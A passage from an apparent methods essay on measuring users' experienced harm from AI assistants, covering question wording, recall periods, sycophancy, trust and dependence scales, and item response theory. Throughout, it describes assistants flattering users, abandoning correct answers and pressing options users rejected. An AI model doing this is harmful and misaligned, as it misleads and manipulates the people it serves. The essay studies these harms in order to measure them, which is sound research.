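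It isn't obvious how many people must have trouble with a question before it needs changing. The PRO-CTCAE developers required at least three. Holch and colleagues sometimes changed a question after one person's comment, as when a patient pointed out that people empty a stoma bag more often than they change it. The lower threshold makes sense when the comment identifies a clear error.

Cognitive interviews can't show whether an answer is true. The user who was flattered about the quarrel would understand "Did the assistant harm you?", remember the right conversation and answer no without hesitation. But an interviewer could learn that the user based this answer on how pleasant the conversation was.

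### Three draft questions and their repairs

The drafts and reactions below are invented, to illustrate the kinds of problem that interviews could uncover.

**Manipulation.** The first draft of the question is "Did the AI manipulate you?", answered yes or no. One interviewee takes "manipulate" to mean lying, another counts any attempt at persuasion, and a third answers no because software can't want anything. The question doesn't name a particular event to recall, so all three go by how much they like the assistant. It also requires them to judge something they can't see, and anyone who only suspects manipulation must still choose yes or no.

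A better draft asks what the user observed: "In the past 7 days, how often did the assistant return to an option you had turned down?" The answers run from "never" to "almost constantly", with a separate box for "I didn't turn anything down". That last answer should be scored as missing rather than zero, because a user who never turned anything down gave the assistant no chance to persist. PRO-CTCAE counts skipped follow-up questions as zero, which is right for nausea because someone who had no nausea can't have had severe nausea.

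The new wording still doesn't measure manipulation, because an assistant also returns to a rejected option when it repeats "please see a doctor" to someone with chest pain who has refused to go. A second question, "How much pressure did you feel to choose it?", would help separate welcome reminders from unwelcome ones, although it wouldn't reveal the assistant's aim. The two answers should stay separate, because people may feel little pressure when they are steered skillfully.

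The first draft of the sycophancy question is "How often did the assistant flatter you and agree with you to keep you happy?", with the answers "now and then", "sometimes" and "often". The question is double-barreled because it combines flattery and agreement, so a user whom the assistant praised but contradicted has no correct answer. It also guesses at the assistant's motive. Few people could say whether "now and then" is less than "sometimes", and the FDA wants options that don't overlap and that reflect real differences in degree.

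Shortening the question to "How often did the assistant agree with you?" solves most of this but misses flattery that contradicts the user. For example, if a user admitted treating a friend badly and the assistant said they had done nothing wrong, the user would accurately report that the assistant disagreed.

Asking about the content of the reply avoids the problem: "Think of the last time you asked the assistant about a disagreement with someone. Did it give any reason why the other person might be right?" The options are "yes", "no", "I don't remember" and "I haven't asked about one". A user can truthfully answer "no" without having noticed any flattery. Sometimes the user was right, so a single "no" proves little, but a higher share of "no" answers among people randomly assigned to one version of an assistant would be informative. Praise for weak business plans would need a separate question.

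**Misinformation.** The first draft of the question is "How much false information did the assistant give you?", with answers from "none" to "a lot". Everyone understands it, but a user who believed ten false statements answers "none", as does a user who received no false statements. This problem appears only when the interviewer asks people how they decided on "none" and they reply that nothing had seemed wrong.

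The revised question is "In the past 7 days, did you find out that something the assistant had told you was wrong?" Respondents choose between "yes", "no, although I checked at least one answer" and "no, and I didn't check any". This measures discovered errors, and the score should be labeled that way. Suppose two people each receive ten false statements. One checks five of them and the other checks one, and each check exposes the error. The first person reports five errors and the second reports one, but the second is worse off because they still hold nine false beliefs, compared with the first person's five. If the survey didn't ask about checking, the more careful user's assistant would look worse.

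### How far back to ask

Asking about a shorter period lowers the number of reports even if everyone's memory is perfect. If an event happens at random, on average r times a day, the chance that it happens at least once in d days is

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−rd)

If something happens at random, once a week on average, the chance of it happening at least once is 63% over seven days and 13% over one day. Results from a survey about the past 24 hours therefore can't be compared directly with results from a survey about the past week.

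Patients' symptom reports changed when hospitals shortened the period they asked about. *Effects of a change in recall period on reporting severe symptoms* (Paudel, Enzinger and colleagues, 2024) examines a program in which cancer patients regularly reported 12 symptoms. Staff who phoned patients about severe symptoms often found that the symptoms had already passed, so the program switched from asking about the past 7 days to asking about the past 24 hours. The odds that a surgery patient's report included a severe symptom fell by 35%. Among chemotherapy patients, those odds did not change significantly, but the odds of reporting a moderate or severe symptom fell by 17%. The study compared the weeks before and after the switch, and the two groups of patients differed somewhat, so the new wording may not explain the whole drop.

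Shorter recall periods rely less on memory, but people have to answer more often and may tire of it. Lee, Basch and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability and validity of PRO-CTCAE® daily reporting with a 24-hour recall period*, found that 21 of 27 items gave acceptably stable answers from one day to the next. However, the response rate fell from 75% on the first day after enrollment to 42% by day 28. The paper cites earlier work in which a seven-day recall period performed better than longer ones, although two and three weeks also performed well.

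For AI assistants, the best recall period depends on the experience. People would probably forget within days how often an assistant returned to a rejected option, so that question is best asked soon after the conversation, or at most a week later. Regret can take months to develop, so a question about the past seven days would miss it if asked right after a bad decision. The misinformation question above covers errors that the user *discovered* in the past week, whenever the assistant made them. Researchers who want to link an error to a particular version of the assistant would also have to ask when the user received the answer.

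Respondents also have to notice the recall period. In the interviews for *Challenges in Using Recommended Quality of Life Measures to Assess Fluctuating Health*, patients tended to skim the instructions, and more of them missed the period when it was part of a long introduction. The PRO-CTCAE developers found that patients kept to the seven-day period better when the wording reminded them of it. It is therefore worth repeating "in the past 7 days" in every question, even though this is tedious.

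### When a question teaches people to see harm

People report more problems when asked about specific ones than when they have to bring them up themselves. Knoerzer and colleagues call this difference well known and give it as one reason doctors' and patients' reports of side effects disagree. For nausea, the higher count is usually more accurate, because a patient who reads "nausea" on a list can compare the word with what they felt.

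People responding to a questionnaire item such as "It kept returning to an option I had turned down" can rely only on their memory of the conversation. The item may help them recognize something that really happened, or it may lead them to reinterpret an ordinary reminder. The FDA warns of a related problem, expectation bias, in which people's answers reflect how they think they should be doing. It recommends trials in which patients don't know which treatment they are getting. AI researchers can often avoid telling people which of two versions of an assistant they are using, but the questionnaire can still reveal what the researchers are looking for.

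Several precautions take little effort. The survey can have a neutral title, such as "Your recent conversations", and ask what the assistant did before asking about harm. It should also include good conduct, such as "It told me when it was unsure", so that the questions don't read like a list of accusations. An open question at the start would record what people mention before they see the researchers' wording.

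These precautions don't help with repeated surveys, because anyone who answered in the first week may watch for the same behavior in the second. Researchers can measure this by giving the questionnaire to a random half of participants in week one and to everyone in week two. If people who have seen it before report more in week two than people seeing it for the first time, the questionnaire has changed what they notice or how they interpret it. Researchers could then check conversation logs to see whether the additional reports match what the assistant did.

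## Questionnaire studies: the scales that already exist

After testing the wording of their questions, researchers give them to several hundred people and use statistics to decide which questions belong together. Several questionnaires about AI assistants have reached this stage. The closest to the harms discussed here is the Social Sycophancy Scale, which has eight statements for rating how much a chatbot flatters and agrees. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) designed it for conversations about relationships and moral dilemmas, where there is no correct answer to compare the chatbot's reply with.

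### From 30 statements to eight

The researchers started from published papers and five online dictionaries rather than from interviews with users. They drew up nine possible aspects of sycophancy, including hedging, deference and excitement, and wrote 30 statements about them with some help from ChatGPT. They acknowledge that these aspects may not match what ordinary people mean by sycophancy.

In Study 1, 291 people each read one of 16 conversations about stress between a person and a chatbot. They rated the chatbot on all 30 statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers then ran an exploratory factor analysis, which is a way of finding groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. It treats each rating as partly the result of an unobserved factor:

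rating = loading × factor + everything else

With standardized ratings, a loading near 1 means that the statement follows the factor closely. If a statement belongs to only one factor, its squared loading is the share of its variation that the factor accounts for. A loading of 0.87 gives 76%, and a loading of 0.57 only 32%.

The researchers chose the number of factors by comparing their results with what random data would produce. They kept three, which together accounted for 38.3% of the variation. They kept statements that loaded above 0.60 on one factor and no higher than 0.30 on the others. They also dropped the statements about sincerity, which gave inconsistent results and impossible estimates. The scale therefore no longer covers insincerity, although two of the five dictionaries include it in the definition.

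The chatbots in Study 1 hardly ever disagreed with users, so responses to the two statements about disagreement varied too little to analyze. For Study 2 the researchers restored those statements, along with others they thought important, for a total of 16. Another 291 people read new conversations in which the chatbot had instructions either to flatter and agree with the user or to challenge them. This time "Disagreed with A's points" had the highest loading, at 0.93. A harm questionnaire could easily lose a good question in the same way. In a sample of contented users, nearly everyone would answer no to "I lost money because of its advice", and a researcher might drop the question for lack of variation.

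Study 2 ended with the eight statements below, in which A is the user. The loadings come from Study 3.

| Factor | Statement about the chatbot | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supported A's viewpoint | 0.75 |
| | Disagreed with A's points (score reversed) | 0.87 |
| | Questioned A's assumptions (score reversed) | 0.71 |
| Obsequiousness | Showed excessive flattery | 0.76 |
| | Appeared eager to please A | 0.89 |
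| | Prioritized getting in A's good graces | 0.77 |
| Excitement | Was enthusiastic about the conversation | 0.57 |
| | Appeared excited to engage with A | 0.85 |

The researchers named the factors themselves, and the three statements under "uncritical agreement" measure whether the chatbot agreed, but not whether it did so uncritically. If A was right, a chatbot that agreed after careful analysis would also get a high score.

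### Checking the structure on new people

When researchers group statements by searching for patterns in data, the grouping may be a fluke of that sample. Rehani and colleagues therefore ran a confirmatory factor analysis on 295 new people in Study 3. They fixed in advance which statements belonged to which factor, then tested how well that model reproduced the relationships in the new data. The three studies included 877 people in total.

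Eight statements give 36 variances and covariances to explain. The model uses 19 estimated numbers to do it, which leaves 17 degrees of freedom (df). The misfit, χ², was 69.34, where a perfect model would give about 17. Since χ² grows with the sample, researchers also report indices that adjust for size. One of them is the RMSEA, which is zero for a perfect fit:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))] = √[(69.34 − 17) / (17 × 294)] ≈ 0.10

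The paper reports 0.11, using an estimation method that allows for non-normal data. That is just over the paper's cutoff of 0.10, and many researchers want 0.08 or less. Two other indices were more favorable. The CFI, which compares the model with one in which the statements are unrelated, was 0.94 out of 1. The SRMR, the typical gap between predicted and observed correlations, was 0.06.

Most of the misfit came from the two reversed statements, about disagreeing and questioning assumptions, which were more closely related than their shared factor could explain. The researchers attributed this to the statements' similar meaning. When they added a link between the two, the RMSEA fell to 0.08 and the CFI rose to 0.97. The change is plausible, but they made it after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on another sample. It also suggests that the agreement factor effectively has closer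 to two separate statements than three.

A single-factor model fitted much worse, which supports the three-part structure. An established four-factor trust questionnaire did less well when Tolsdorf and colleagues tested it with new people, as they could recover only three factors.

### What internal consistency means

Researchers usually summarize how well a set of questions hangs together with Cronbach's alpha. For k questions with an average correlation of r, its standardized form is

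α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A long questionnaire can reach a high alpha even if its questions are loosely related. Twenty questions with an average correlation of 0.30 give an alpha of 0.90, almost the same as the 0.91 from eight questions with an average correlation of 0.55. The Social Sycophancy Scale reached 0.86 in Study 2 and 0.83 in Study 3, which is good for eight statements.

A second coefficient, omega hierarchical, estimates how much of the variation in total scores comes from one general factor. It was 0.70 at first and 0.61 in Study 3. These values suggest that people form a general impression of sycophancy, but over a third of the variation in Study 3 came from the separate factors and error.

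Cronbach's alpha suits a reflective model, in which one trait causes all the answers, but harms may not fit that model. A user may lose money on an assistant's advice without ever being flattered by it, or the reverse. If a questionnaire covers both harms, its items together define the concept (a composite model), and a low alpha would not be a defect. A developer who dropped items to raise alpha could be left with several items about the same harm.

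### Telling a flatterer from a critic

In Study 2 the flattering chatbots averaged 4.09 on the scale and the challenging ones 2.70. With a standard deviation of about 0.60, the difference is

d = (4.09 − 2.70) / 0.60 ≈ 2.32

Differences above 0.8 usually count as large. In Study 3 the figure was 1.57, smaller but still very large.

The comparison was easy, though, because one chatbot had instructions to flatter and the other to push back. There was no ordinary assistant in between, so it is unknown whether the scale could distinguish two versions of a real product. Each study used only 16 conversations, with about 18 people rating each one. The analysis treated those ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is for conversations in general.

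### Someone else's conversation

Participants in these studies read a stranger's conversation with a chatbot and judged how the chatbot had treated the stranger, so the Social Sycophancy Scale is an observer-reported measure. The difference of 2.32 means that outsiders can recognize strong flattery in a transcript, but it isn't evidence that people recognize flattery aimed at themselves.

There are good reasons to expect a gap. Rehani and colleagues point out that people who think they are right may mistake flattery for well-founded agreement, and that even insincere flattery can win people over.

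Some of the statements would probably work better than others if reworded in the first person. The user in the quarrel over the guest list could truthfully report that the assistant "supported my viewpoint". To agree that it "showed excessive flattery", they would first have to decide that the praise was undeserved. Researchers could test this by having both users and strangers rate the users' conversations. Statements that the two groups rated similarly would be candidates for a user-reported measure. The others would still be useful for rating logs.

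### Does excitement belong in the score?

People who gave higher excitement ratings tended to like the chatbot more. In Studies 2 and 3, these ratings correlated at about 0.25 with trust and 0.3 with wanting to use the chatbot. Ratings of obsequiousness correlated negatively with trust, at −0.26 and −0.34. These opposite relationships largely cancel out in the total score, which has a correlation with trust of about −0.1, so anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that sycophancy has almost nothing to do with trust.

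The total can also hide differences between chatbots, because it averages all eight statements. Suppose one chatbot agrees with everything in a flat tone and scores 4.5 for agreement, 2.5 for obsequiousness and 2 for excitement. Another sounds excited but will disagree, and scores 2.5, 2.5 and 5. Both have a total of 3.125. A developer could even lower the total by making an assistant less cheerful without changing how much it agrees.

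Experts don't regard excitement as sycophantic. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, asked 106 researchers in sycophancy and related fields to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Expressing excitement about engaging with the user averaged −0.16, about neutral. Giving up a correct answer when the user objects had the highest average, 2.13, and unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. Leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings averaged 0.39, but opinions varied widely.

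Almost all the experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed about what it is. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.184. The group average had a reliability of 0.96 because there were 106 raters, and the formula for alpha gives 0.96 for that many raters with a correlation of 0.184. A large panel therefore produces a stable ranking of behaviors, but a scale developer who consults only two or three experts could get quite different advice depending on whom they ask.

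The disagreement already affects comparisons of products. Ye and colleagues describe two automated tests of sycophancy that ranked Gemini at opposite extremes. The test that checks whether a model gives in to factual objections ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered, while the one that examines how a model gives personal advice ranked it as the least.

One reason to keep excitement in the scale is that enthusiasm may be part of what makes flattery pleasant, which could help explain why people return to a flattering chatbot. Factor analysis can't settle this causal hypothesis, because it shows which ratings go together but can't determine which of them belong to the concept. For a harm measure, it is safer to report the three factors separately and leave enthusiasm out of any harm score until someone shows that it causes harm.

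### Language models as raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so in Study 4 three language models applied the scale to 838 conversations. All three rated flattering and challenging chatbots further apart than people had, with differences between 4.47 and 5.09. Rehani and colleagues call this a proof of concept because each model rated each conversation only once and they did not test whether the models agreed with one another. The model versions given in the methods also differ from those in the discussion.

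People saw only a modest difference in excitement between the two kinds of chatbot (d = 0.46 in Study 2), while the models' ratings differed by more than 3.5 standard deviations. These figures aren't strictly comparable because people and models rated different numbers of conversations, but the gap suggests that the models gave flattering chatbots high ratings on everything. That would make the models' separate factor scores unreliable.

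Some researchers go further and have a model estimate a person's psychological state from what that person writes. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Long-term Measurements* that, without careful validation, such scores are only weak approximations that hold in particular contexts. A model that can rate the praise in a log may still be unable to tell how the user felt about it.

### Trust in one's own assistant

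With PT-LLM-8, unlike the sycophancy scale, people rate the assistant they use themselves. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues took eight topics from TrustLLM, a framework for testing language models, and wrote one item for each (*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*). Every item begins "I trust my primary LLM will" and continues with a phrase such as "provide unbiased and fair responses". People answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Experts reviewed the wording, and the researchers checked in a pilot study that people understood it.

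The final sample was 752 people in the UK, with an average age of about 29. All of them used their main model almost daily or relied on it heavily, so the results don't cover occasional users or people who stopped using one after a bad experience. One factor accounted for most of the shared variance in the answers, and alpha was 0.90. The scale worked much the same way for men and women.

The fit was weaker. A one-factor model of eight items should have 20 degrees of freedom, but the published one has 17, which implies three extra links between items. Even with those links, the RMSEA was 0.09. The researchers simulated data from their model and concluded that chance could explain such a value. But 95% of the simulated values fell between about 0.05 and 0.08, so chance looks like a poor explanation.

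The larger problem for measuring harm is that Yankouskaya and colleagues compared the scores only with self-reports of personality, skill, perceived helpfulness and habits of use. These could not show whether the trust was justified, because users who never noticed an assistant's errors may rate its accuracy highly. Low scores are also ambiguous, since they could come from bad experiences or from general suspicion of AI. The scale would be more informative alongside a test of how accurate each person's assistant was.

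### Dependence and companionship

Researchers have produced many more questionnaires about dependence on chatbots. These do ask users about themselves, and often about harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomized study, includes the items "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success" and "I suffer from sleep deprivation due to excessive use of the chatbot." Users can answer the first by remembering what they tried, but to agree with the second they must also judge their use excessive and blame it for their lack of sleep. Someone with little insight into their habits could therefore honestly disagree, even if the statement were true of them.

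Many of the questions come from research on other habits. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) and found questions adapted from ones about smartphones, social media, computers and even fast food. Their main objection is that borrowed addiction criteria assume heavy AI use resembles gambling or gaming, which researchers ought to test.

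They also found that the questions often don't match the concept. Seven studies in their comparison defined the problem as relying on AI in place of one's own thinking, but only two mainly asked about that. Three used questions about addiction-like behavior, and two used a mixture. One of the mixed questionnaires has a factor named "functional dependence" that largely measures trust in the model's answers. Scales with different names can also contain nearly the same questions. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) had to remove overlapping items before combining several dependence scales.

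The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has some of the better evidence. According to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review that counts at least seven such instruments, the scale's developers tested 11 items on 1,040 Taiwanese adults and found that scores were stable when people answered twice. People with higher scores tended to spend more time on ChatGPT and to be more depressed. Dagnino and colleagues found the link with depression in several studies, but its direction is unclear because depression may lead people to use chatbots more.

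*Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* uses a shorter, six-item scale, made by changing questions about conversational AI to refer to generative AI. Researchers tested it on 677 people. The fit was excellent (CFI 0.99), which means that the answers form a consistent pattern, but not that people with high scores have been harmed.

Questionnaires about companionship may measure benefits rather than harm. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* adapted 20 questions about support from "people online" by replacing that phrase with "AI chat tools". The researchers warn that this isn't a minor change of wording. A high score also can't show that a chatbot is harmless, since users may feel supported by replies that keep them away from their friends.

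| Scale | Who answers, about what | Source of questions | Sample | Statistical model | Group comparisons and outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Sycophancy Scale | Strangers, about a chatbot in a transcript | Dictionaries and research papers | 877 people in three studies | Three correlated factors | Separates flattering from challenging chatbots |
| PT-LLM-8 | Users, about trust in their main model | TrustLLM framework | 752 UK users | One factor | Similar structure for men and women; other self-reports |
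| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Users, about their own use | Criteria for gaming disorder | 1,040 Taiwanese adults | Factor analysis | Men score higher; linked to usage time and depression |
| Six-item problematic use scale | Users, about their own use | Earlier scale on conversational AI | 677 people | Factor analysis, one overall score | Correlates at 0.35 with intolerance of uncertainty |
| Perceived support from chatbots | Users, about support they felt | Scale on support from people online | Vocational college students | Four dimensions from the original scale | Studied alongside loneliness in three survey waves |

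### How much of the case these scales make

Of the FDA's eight components, the scales are strongest on scoring (E) and random error (G), which factor analysis and alpha address directly. However, most of the evidence on random error comes from a single sitting. Only the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, among those in the table, has evidence from more than one.

There is much less evidence on coverage (B) and understanding (D). Scale developers mostly took their questions from dictionaries, technical frameworks and addiction manuals, although Dagnino and colleagues mention one dependence scale that drew partly on in-depth interviews. A pilot or comments from research assistants can catch confusing wording, but cognitive interviews would also show how people decide on an answer.

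The sycophancy scale has experimental evidence on whether its scores track harm that matters in people's lives (H), but the experiment was about the chatbot's conduct. The dependence scales are about the user's life, but the evidence for them is mostly correlations with other questionnaires. PT-LLM-8 has the best evidence on whether something other than the intended concept affects its scores (F), but that evidence covers only gender.

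None of the five scales covers experienced harm from manipulation, sycophancy and misinformation together, and none includes an item on whether users felt manipulated. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale comes closest to measuring experienced harm, with items on loss of control and impaired functioning, but it covers only overuse. Combining the existing scales wouldn't measure this harm either, because a stranger's rating of flattery and a user's trust in an assistant don't add up to an amount of harm.

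## Calibrating an item bank with item response theory

Each of these scales has its own scoring, so researchers can't compare a 3 on one with a 3 on another. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that address this by placing people and questions on the same scale. The models estimate how likely someone with a given level of a trait, written θ (theta), is to choose each answer. Once researchers have estimated these probabilities for a large set of questions, they have a calibrated item bank and can compare people who answered different questions from it. But this works only if the answers depend on a single trait, which isn't true for many harms from AI assistants.

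### One trait or a list of events

Before calibration, developers have to decide whether their measure is reflective or composite. The FDA's example of a reflective measure is a questionnaire about leg mobility, because poor mobility causes trouble both with stairs and with walking a block. Its example of a composite measure is a questionnaire about basic activities of daily living, such as washing, dressing and eating. Someone can lose the ability to do one of these and keep the others, so the answers don't have to correlate.

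Felt pressure could plausibly be reflective. If an assistant became pushier, more people would probably agree with "I felt pushed toward one option", "I found it hard to say no" and "I felt guilty about ignoring its suggestion". "Harm from AI" as a whole looks more like a list of events that need not share an underlying cause. One user loses money, another quarrels with a friend, and a third hands in a report with an invented source.

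Software will still produce an IRT score for such a list, but the score won't measure anything in particular. Reise, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Matching IRT Models to Patient-Reported Outcomes Constructs*, explain that when answers have more than one common cause, it is unclear what mixture of causes θ represents. The estimates can also change radically when researchers add or remove a few items. For instance, if a developer dropped the question about money, the "harm" score could become mostly a measure of embarrassment.

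Researchers can check which model fits by looking at correlations first. A reflective model predicts that the items correlate, so answers that hardly correlate count strongly against it. The reverse doesn't hold, because unrelated harms can correlate too. Suppose only 20% of users ever ask an assistant for serious advice. Of these, half lose money and half quarrel with a friend, and the two events are independent of each other. Among all users, 10% lose money, 10% have a quarrel, and 5% have both, when chance alone would predict 1%. The correlation is

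(0.05 − 0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.44

That would be respectable for two items on a real scale, but it comes entirely from the 80% of users who answer no to both questions. *Assessing dimensionality in dichotomous items when many subjects have all-zero responses* (Christensen, Wall and Moustaki, 2022) addresses this problem in psychiatric data and proposes mixture models, which allow for separate groups of people. A simpler precaution is to recalculate the correlations among people who use assistants in similar ways.

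For a stronger test, researchers could randomly assign people to a pushy or a neutral assistant and see whether the answers to all the pressure items shift together, by about as much as the model predicts. If only one item shifts, it probably measures something the others don't. Even if they all shift as predicted, good statistical fit wouldn't prove that a single cause exists. As Reise and colleagues point out, it shows only that one number describes the differences between people reasonably well.

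The FDA asks developers of a reflective measure to name their statistical model and show that its assumptions hold. It asks developers of a composite to justify their choice of items, perhaps through a consensus process with patients, and the way they combine the answers. Adding up the answers gives every item equal weight, so losing $5,000 would count the same as sending an embarrassing email. Reporting such events separately may be better. The agency accepts that a measure can have both reflective and composite features, and a harm questionnaire could report an IRT score for felt pressure next to a plain list of events.

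### From a trait level to an answer

The graded response model, which the statistician Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, suits items with ordered answers such as "never", "rarely", "sometimes" and "often". For each answer above the lowest, it gives the probability that a person chooses that answer or a higher one:

P(answer at or above category k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

Researchers usually set the average of θ at 0 and its standard deviation at 1, so a person at θ = 1 is one standard deviation above the average. The threshold bₖ is the trait level at which someone has a 50% chance of choosing answer k or higher. An item with four answers has three thresholds. The slope a, also called discrimination, determines how steeply that probability rises around each threshold.

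Take an invented item, "In the past 7 days, how often did you feel pressure from the assistant to choose a particular option?", with a = 2 and thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. For a person at θ = 1, the model gives

- at least "rarely": 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73
- at least "sometimes": 1 / (1 + e¹) ≈ 0.27
- "often": 1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 0.05

Subtracting each cumulative probability from the one before it gives the probability of each answer. The chance of "never" is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, the chance of "rarely" is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, and so on.

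| Trait level θ | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

Someone at θ = −1 answers "never" 95% of the time and someone at θ = −2 does so 99% of the time, so their answers to this item barely distinguish them. In a normally distributed population, about 84% of people lie below θ = 1, and about 65% of all people would answer "never".

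Slopes vary a great deal between questions. In *State of the psychometric methods*, Stover, McLeod and colleagues (2019) fitted this model to 51 questions about depression as a teaching example. "I felt hopeless" had a slope of 4.46, while "I lost weight without trying" had a slope of only 0.57. Between θ = 0 and θ = 2, the chance of reporting any hopelessness rises from about 16% to over 99%, but the chance of reporting any weight loss rises only from 25% to 51%. People lose weight for many reasons, such as illness, so reporting weight loss is weak evidence of depression.

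"I lost money after following its advice" might have a similarly low slope in a bank of items about pressure, since people also lose money on advice they weren't pressured to follow. That would be a good reason to leave the item out of the pressure score, but not to stop asking about money.

### How precise a score is, and for whom

Internal consistency gives one figure for a whole questionnaire, but in IRT precision depends on a person's trait level. The relevant quantity is information. An item is informative at a given θ if the probabilities of its answers change quickly there:

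information at θ = sum over the answers of (rate of change of P with θ)² / P

For the invented item, information is 1.16 at θ = 1, 0.80 at θ = 0 and 0.18 at θ = −1. *Optimized questionnaire item selection for tracking the progression of motor symptoms* (2026), a study of questionnaires for Parkinson's disease, uses two facts that make this quantity convenient. The information from several items is the sum of their separate contributions, and the standard error of a person's score follows directly from the total:

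standard error = 1 / √information

With information of 10, the standard error is 0.32. Since θ has a variance of 1, the usual reliability formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91, close to the roughly 0.90 that Stover and colleagues give.

A researcher would need nine items like the invented one to reach information of 10 at θ = 1. The same precision would take 56 items at θ = −1 and nearly 380 at θ = −2, which is too many questions to ask people about pressure they haven't felt.

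Developers may not be able to write milder questions for some traits. Reise (2009), in *The Emergence of Item Response Theory Models*, observes that the low end of anger is the absence of anger, not love. In three large banks of questions about depression, anger and anxiety, no item had a first threshold below −1, and around half of the first thresholds were above zero. This was the case even though the banks' developers had searched the existing questionnaires exhaustively and offered five answers per question, partly to spread the thresholds out.

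A researcher who wants to find users who feel strong pressure can accept imprecise scores for everyone else. Imprecision matters more when comparing two versions of an assistant among ordinary users. If most people answer "never" about both, the versions' average scores will barely differ even if one is a little pushier, and the researcher will need a very large sample to detect the difference.

### Adaptive tests and short forms

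With a calibrated bank, a computer can choose the questions separately for each person. *Swedish translation and cross-cultural adaptation of eight pediatric item banks* describes the procedure, known as computerized adaptive testing, as repeatedly selecting the most suitable item in light of the earlier answers. In a bank about pressure it could go like this:

1. Everyone starts with an item that is informative near the middle of the scale.
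2. The computer estimates θ and a standard error from the answer.
3. It asks whichever remaining item has the most information at that estimate.
4. It stops when the standard error falls below a set limit, or after a maximum number of items.

A person who answers "often" to a mild question next gets one about stronger pressure. If a person keeps answering "never", the standard error may not fall to the limit, because the bank has no informative items at that level. The program therefore needs another stopping rule, such as ending after four answers of "never".

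Adaptive testing is unsafe for a list of unrelated AI harms, because someone who felt no pressure may still have lost money, and the test would skip the question about money. It also shows the more alarming questions mainly to people who have already reported something. If questions can teach people to see harm, they would affect this group differently from everyone else.

A short form avoids the second problem by giving everyone the same few items from the bank. Stover and colleagues built two ten-item forms to show the trade-off between coverage and precision. They chose items for the first mainly to cover the official diagnostic criteria for depression, and items for the second mainly for precision. The first covered nine of the 11 criteria and the second only five, but the second measured more precisely. Both had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.95, so alpha alone would not have revealed the difference.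 A short form for AI pressure made up of the items with the steepest slopes might include five versions of a question about feeling pushed and none about guilt.

With separate symptom questions, such as those in PRO-CTCAE, a company could leave out the ones on which its product does badly. An item bank could also reduce this risk. If all the items measure one trait on one scale, the choice of items affects a score's precision but shouldn't systematically raise or lower the score. This protection disappears if the items measure different things.

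### How PROMIS built its banks

The largest precedent for such a project is the Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement Information System (PROMIS), which the US National Institutes of Health and seven research institutions started in late 2004. Researchers had many competing questionnaires for pain, fatigue and depression and couldn't compare results across studies. Researchers who study dependence on chatbots now have the same problem. The table draws on Reise and on the project's own account, *A Walk Through the First Four Years* (PROMIS, 2009).

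| Step | What PROMIS did | Possible counterpart for felt pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Gathered over 7,000 existing questions | Take items from existing scales and write new ones from user interviews |
| Sort and cut | Dropped about 30% as redundant and 45% as outside its definitions | Drop items that require users to know the assistant's aim |
| Standardize | Rewrote most items to cover 7 days, nearly all with five answers | Use one recall period and one set of answers |
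| Interview | Tested each item on at least five people | Include satisfied users and people with weaker reading skills |
| Field test | Collected answers from over 20,000 people | Include enough people who felt strong pressure |
| Calibrate | Produced 11 banks of 12 to 125 items | Produce one bank for each trait |

The field test included roughly 1,100 items, too many for one person to answer. PROMIS therefore gave some people random subsets of items from many areas, to study the overall structure, and gave others every item from one or two areas, to estimate slopes and thresholds. The finished banks have 28 items for depression and 125 for physical function. Respondents answer about five questions a minute, so an adaptive test of nine areas takes about ten minutes.

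The developers also had to choose a reference group whose average would define a score of zero. They chose a subsample that matched the 2000 US census. Reise notes that this compresses the scores of seriously ill patients, while a clinical reference group would have spread them out and compressed everyone else's. For AI assistants, the reference group could be all adults, all users, or everyone who asked for advice that week. A user with average θ among those who asked for advice might be well above average among all adults. The reference group also needs a date, because the population of users is changing quickly.

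### Checking the assumptions

Before accepting a bank, PROMIS checked several assumptions of the item response model. The first is unidimensionality, meaning that one factor explains the correlations among answers to the items. Researchers check it with factor analysis.

The second is local independence. Among people with the same θ, the answer to one item should not help predict the answer to another. "It repeated a suggestion after I said no" and "It kept returning to an option I had turned down" would almost certainly fail, since they describe the same behavior. If they were really one question asked twice, the model would count their information as about 2.3 at θ = 1 when the true figure was about 1.2. Near-duplicates also pull θ toward whatever they share. In the Social Sycophancy Scale, the two statements about disagreeing and questioning assumptions showed this kind of dependence.

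Monotonicity, the third assumption, means that people with more of the trait should tend to give higher answers. The item "How often did you argue with the assistant?" could violate it. Users under mild pressure may argue more than those under none, while users under heavy pressure may have given up arguing. Users under very different levels of pressure would then get the same score on the item.

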